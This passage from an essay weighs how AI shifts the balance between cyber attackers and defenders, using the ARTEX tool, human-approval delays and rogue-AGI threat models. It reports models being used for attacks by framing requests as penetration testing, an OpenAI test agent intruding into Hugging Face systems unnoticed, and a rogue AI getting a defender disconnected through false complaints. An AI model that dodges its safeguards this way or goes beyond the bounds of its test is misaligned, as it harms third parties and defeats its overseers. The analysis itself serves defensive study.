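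ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects one. The FBI found that attackers' copies most often used Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. It attributed this to their balance of ability, low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

This is decent evidence that attackers like cheap models with few safeguards. It is weaker evidence against open weights themselves, since a company could sell a closed model that has equally few. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT. In one of the most serious cases, an attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

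Some accounts overstate the damage. Infosecurity Magazine writes that a compromise involving ConnectWise, a maker of backup software, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer environments. IBTimes UK explains that attackers tried to sign in to that many. iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress found at least 162 actually compromised, about 7% of the total.

Open models are still some way behind closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that matter most here. An article in Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but worse at these skills. A defender whose hosted model refuses to look for flaws may therefore find that an open replacement is weakest at that task. An attacker who relies on open models has the same handicap.

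The defender could lose even this option. Rogin and Frankel reported in August that Washington was considering limits on American companies' access to Chinese open models. Another Lawfare article opposes an outright ban, partly because GLM-5.2 was so useful to Hugging Face, and mentions reports that Beijing might restrict exports of new models. An American bank would have to obey a U.S. ban, which would do little to stop a criminal abroad who had already downloaded the model. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that safeguards similarly put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models elsewhere.

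Removing the safeguards from closed models would also help attackers, who could then use the best model without having to disguise their purpose. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that AI companies should instead control who gets which abilities. It makes sense for a bank to apply for vetted access and keep an open model ready in case the application fails or the service blocks a request.

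### Permission to attack

Even if its model never refuses, the bank still needs permission to attack anyone else's system. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) argue that an AI that follows its owner's intentions has to stay within the law, because the owner is liable for what it does. A private security company, for example, can defend its client's servers but has few legal options beyond them.

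These limits restrict the bank little when it tests what triggers its own freeze rule, because it may run the tests on a copy as often as it likes. They matter more where the rule depends on other companies. If the bank buys its fraud list from a supplier, for example, an attacker could try to get an innocent company onto the list by sending the supplier false reports. The bank would need the supplier's consent to test that attack, which an attacker would attempt without asking.

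An attacker can also try a trick against 1,000 websites and learn how their owners respond, while each owner may lawfully test only its own site. Owners can partly make up for this by sharing their results, though a company may not want to tell its competitors how to shut it down.

The law also limits what the bank can do after it detects an attack. It generally may not break into the attacker's machine to find out what is coming, even if its AI could. That would rule out using the decoy system Mantis to do so, but not using it to trap the attacker's agent in fake folders.

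### Testing without doing damage

Owners can let AI agents test live systems if they accept the risk. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared how well seven AI agents and ten professionals could attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. An owner who wants to test whether an attacker could trigger the system's automatic defenses faces a harder choice, because a successful test would cut off service to real people.

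An attacker can see the full effect of the mass lockout by carrying it out, locking 10,000 accounts and causing 833 hours of help-desk calls. An owner won't do that to its own customers, but it might lock 100 accounts whose users have agreed to take part. Those users would make about eight hours of calls, which a few employees can handle in an afternoon. The test would confirm that an outsider can lock accounts, but it would miss the collapse of the help desk, which is most of the harm.

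A defender can simulate the calls instead, but the result depends on guesses about how long people wait and how many give up.

The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during an OpenAI test, also shows why testers need limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been notified. A bank that tells an agent to cause as much disruption as possible has to be very sure that the agent can't reach anything outside the test copy. Building and monitoring that isolation takes time and money that a criminal doesn't have to spend.

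### Waiting for approval

Waiting for human approval slows the defender during an attack. Suppose an intruder needs three hours to gain privileged access, as in the faster ARTEX cases, and the company must take six actions to stop the intruder. If each action in turn waits 30 minutes for approval, the last approval arrives just as the intruder finishes. If a manager approves all six together, the company can stop the intruder after about half an hour with an AI that works no faster.

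Being able to reach a responder matters as much as how quickly the responder decides. The Hugging Face intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

An owner can also approve some actions in advance, such as disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour. But those actions then become automatic responses again, and an attacker may try to trigger them. The bank can sensibly approve disconnecting a laptop in advance because a false alarm interrupts one person's work for an hour. It should keep a person in charge of freezing a payroll account, at least until it has narrowed the freeze.

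Some of this caution comes from doubts about the AI, so a bank might require less approval if it could show that its agent rarely makes mistakes and resists manipulation. Some caution would remain even with a perfect agent, because customers and regulators expect a person to answer for a decision that stops a company from paying its staff. Criminals have no such customers and can let their agents act without approval, although a careful intruder may also want to approve risky steps so that the agent doesn't expose the operation.

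### Equal models, unequal use

A defender that is free to use its AI may still not use it well. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Mozilla's weekly releases do little for such an organization if it takes a month to install them. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year.

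Neglecting security can be reasonable. The paper argues that many companies with weak security have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. If breaking into a small company takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and yields $2,000 on average, an attacker who wants to make money won't bother. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the same attack makes a profit of $1,900, even though the company's defenses haven't changed.

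The company could buy the same AI for the same $100, but it would also need someone to set up a copy of its system, read the results and change the settings without breaking anything. According to the paper, companies like this tend to increase their spending sharply only after a successful attack. The FBI's description of ARTEX suggests that their neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, will be harmed first, because the tool is especially good at finding them.

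These companies may be less exposed to induced responses. According to the paper, many of them don't use standard tools such as intrusion detection and haven't automated important processes, so an attacker has fewer automatic responses to trigger. This helps them little, because the attacker can usually break in instead. The danger may come when such a company buys an automatic defense and leaves it on the default settings.

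### What attackers have to avoid

Attackers also have limits. They usually have to stay hidden, and AI can make that harder. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX generates noisy traffic that may trigger alarms, although its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. An attacker who uses a hosted model also has to get past the provider's safeguards and may lose the account. According to CBS News, Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that misused Claude.

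Attackers may also go to prison. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations, and most of the attacks used ARTEX, according to iAfrica. The group had stolen about 8.2 million records. One objective of a cyber strategy that the FBI published in September 2026 is to identify who is behind attacks.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* explains that investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as reusing malware or building exploits in a familiar way. If hundreds of groups use the same tool with the same models, their attacks may look more alike, making this evidence less useful. The threat of arrest also deters some attackers much more than others. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with China, and such a group has little to fear from foreign police while it stays at home.

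Attackers' need to hide gives an automatic defense less protection from abuse, since someone who locks a rival out of an auction may need to stay anonymous for only a few minutes.

### When the attacker is a misaligned AI

In the first post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that out-of-control AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most of the intellectual work people do) will have "asymmetric advantages over good AGIs". The out-of-control AGIs could steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also wouldn't have to get different groups of people to agree before acting.

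These advantages come from permission and coordination, so an equally intelligent defender wouldn't remove them. If Byrnes is right, they are a serious problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because even if a good AGI could copy the strategy of starting a pandemic, it would have no acceptable use for it.

The post by otto.barten and Martin adds that lawful defenders have advantages too. They may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, while a rogue AI has to steal or fake all of these. But an AI working for the police could act only within its own country, and only after the other AI had broken a law. If a rogue AI could gain power legally by persuading people, the police AI would have no grounds to stop it.

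They suggest that governments could take over the defensive AI or pass more permissive laws for it, but admit that such laws might be dangerous. They also favor overlapping layers of defense, but warn that this fails if winning in one area, such as control of a weapon, is enough for a takeover. They conclude that nobody yet knows which side would have the advantage.

In a comment on the post, Seth Herd recommended Byrnes's later essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), particularly for its discussion of nuclear weapons. Herd thinks defenses like those in the post might work against AGI but not against an AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He thinks they would provide months or years of extra safety.

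For automatic defenses, the main practical difference is what the attacker has to lose. A rogue AI can't go to prison, but it needs computers to run on, and the companies that own them can switch it off. A lawful defender therefore has a strong option, which is to report the machines and expect help. But if a hosting company automatically disconnects customers after enough complaints, a rogue AI could also trigger a disconnection by sending false complaints about the defender's machines.
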